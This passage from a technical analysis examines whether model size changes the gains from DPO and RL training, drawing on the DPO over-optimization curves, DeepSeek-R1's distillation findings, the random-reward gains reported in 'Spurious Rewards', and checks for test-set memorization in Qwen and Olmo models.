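Comparable work on DPO covers a narrower range of sizes. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, varying $\beta$ and measuring how far each model had moved from its SFT checkpoint. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates roughly followed

$$W(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve rises to a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls, so training past that point makes the summaries worse even as the DPO loss keeps improving. Larger models had better win rates at the same divergence and were less prone to this decline.

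Those results come from one task and from models smaller than most of Ai2's. They suggest that DPO should do less damage in larger models. Tülu 2's mathematics scores on MT-Bench weakly fit that pattern, but its TydiQA scores don't, since the 70B model lost the most. However, Rafailov and colleagues measured over-optimization on the task they trained, while TydiQA tests languages that were almost absent from Tülu 2's preference data. A larger model might well be less prone to over-optimization on the trained task and still lose more ability in those languages. Measuring the KL divergence of each DPO checkpoint from its SFT checkpoint would show whether DPO had simply changed the 70B model more than the smaller ones.

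### What DeepSeek reported about smaller models

Ai2 likened its finding at 405B to one in the DeepSeek-R1 report of January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its 671B base model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. Qwen2.5 32B, trained in a similar way for more than 10,000 steps, reached 47.0%, about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size. Finetuning Qwen2.5 32B on answers from DeepSeek-R1 instead gave 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that small models improve more from imitating a strong model than from reinforcement learning alone.

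The version published in *Nature* that September adds that early attempts with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model gave no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers got longer, these models tended to repeat themselves.

DeepSeek's result agrees with Ai2's claim only in broad direction. DeepSeek compared models with different pretraining, and its main argument was about imitation versus reinforcement learning. It also started from base models and trained them to write long chains of reasoning, whereas Tülu 3 405B had already been through SFT and DPO and was limited to 1,024 tokens per answer. DeepSeek's result also doesn't explain why Tülu 3 gained less at 70B than at 8B.

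The failures at 7B and 16B don't generalize either, since Tan and colleagues obtained substantial gains from Qwen2.5 7B on easier problems. AIME problems are so hard that a weak model may almost never solve one, so reinforcement learning has almost no correct answers to reward.

### Random rewards and the role of the base model

Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Spurious Rewards*, published in 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B under several reward schemes. Its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by 21.4 points when they assigned rewards at random, 24.1 when they rewarded wrong answers, and 29.1 when they rewarded correct ones. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or from rewarding wrong answers, and some got worse.

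Training with random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, though it can't teach the model mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in about 65% of answers, without running it, and those answers were more often correct than the rest. After training with random rewards, the share was above 90%. Shao and colleagues traced this partly to clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before the clip takes effect. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which is higher than any probability can be, so the upper clip never restrains it. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but the clip holds back unlikely tokens more and so favours what the model already tends to do.

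Memorization is another possible cause. In 2025, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. If a model was trained on the test questions, almost any further training that makes its answers more consistent could raise its score.

Ettinger and colleagues used random rewards to check whether Olmo 3's reinforcement learning gains come from leaked test questions. They trained the 7B base model as they had for RL-Zero, but with rewards unrelated to correctness. Test scores did not improve, which makes leakage a less likely explanation. The result is not conclusive, since a model could have been trained on the questions and still lack a behavior that random rewards would strengthen. They tested only the 7B model, so the result doesn't show whether larger Olmo models would respond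 differently.

The base model matters because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces sometimes. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one answer in a group of 16 is correct is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That is 1.6% for $p = 0.001$, 15% for $p = 0.01$ and 81% for $p = 0.1$. More parameters or more mathematics in pretraining can raise $p$, and the effect on GRPO is the same either way.

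This affects Ai2's model series unequally. Within OLMo 2, a difference in RLVR gains could reflect the larger models' extra mathematics in mid-training as much as their size. This is less of a concern for Tülu 3, because Meta pretrained its three base models on largely the same data. But most of the controlled evidence for a size effect comes from Qwen2.5, the family whose mathematics scores are easiest to raise without teaching the models anything. The Llama runs by Tan and colleagues are the better guide to Tülu 3, but they only go up to 70B.
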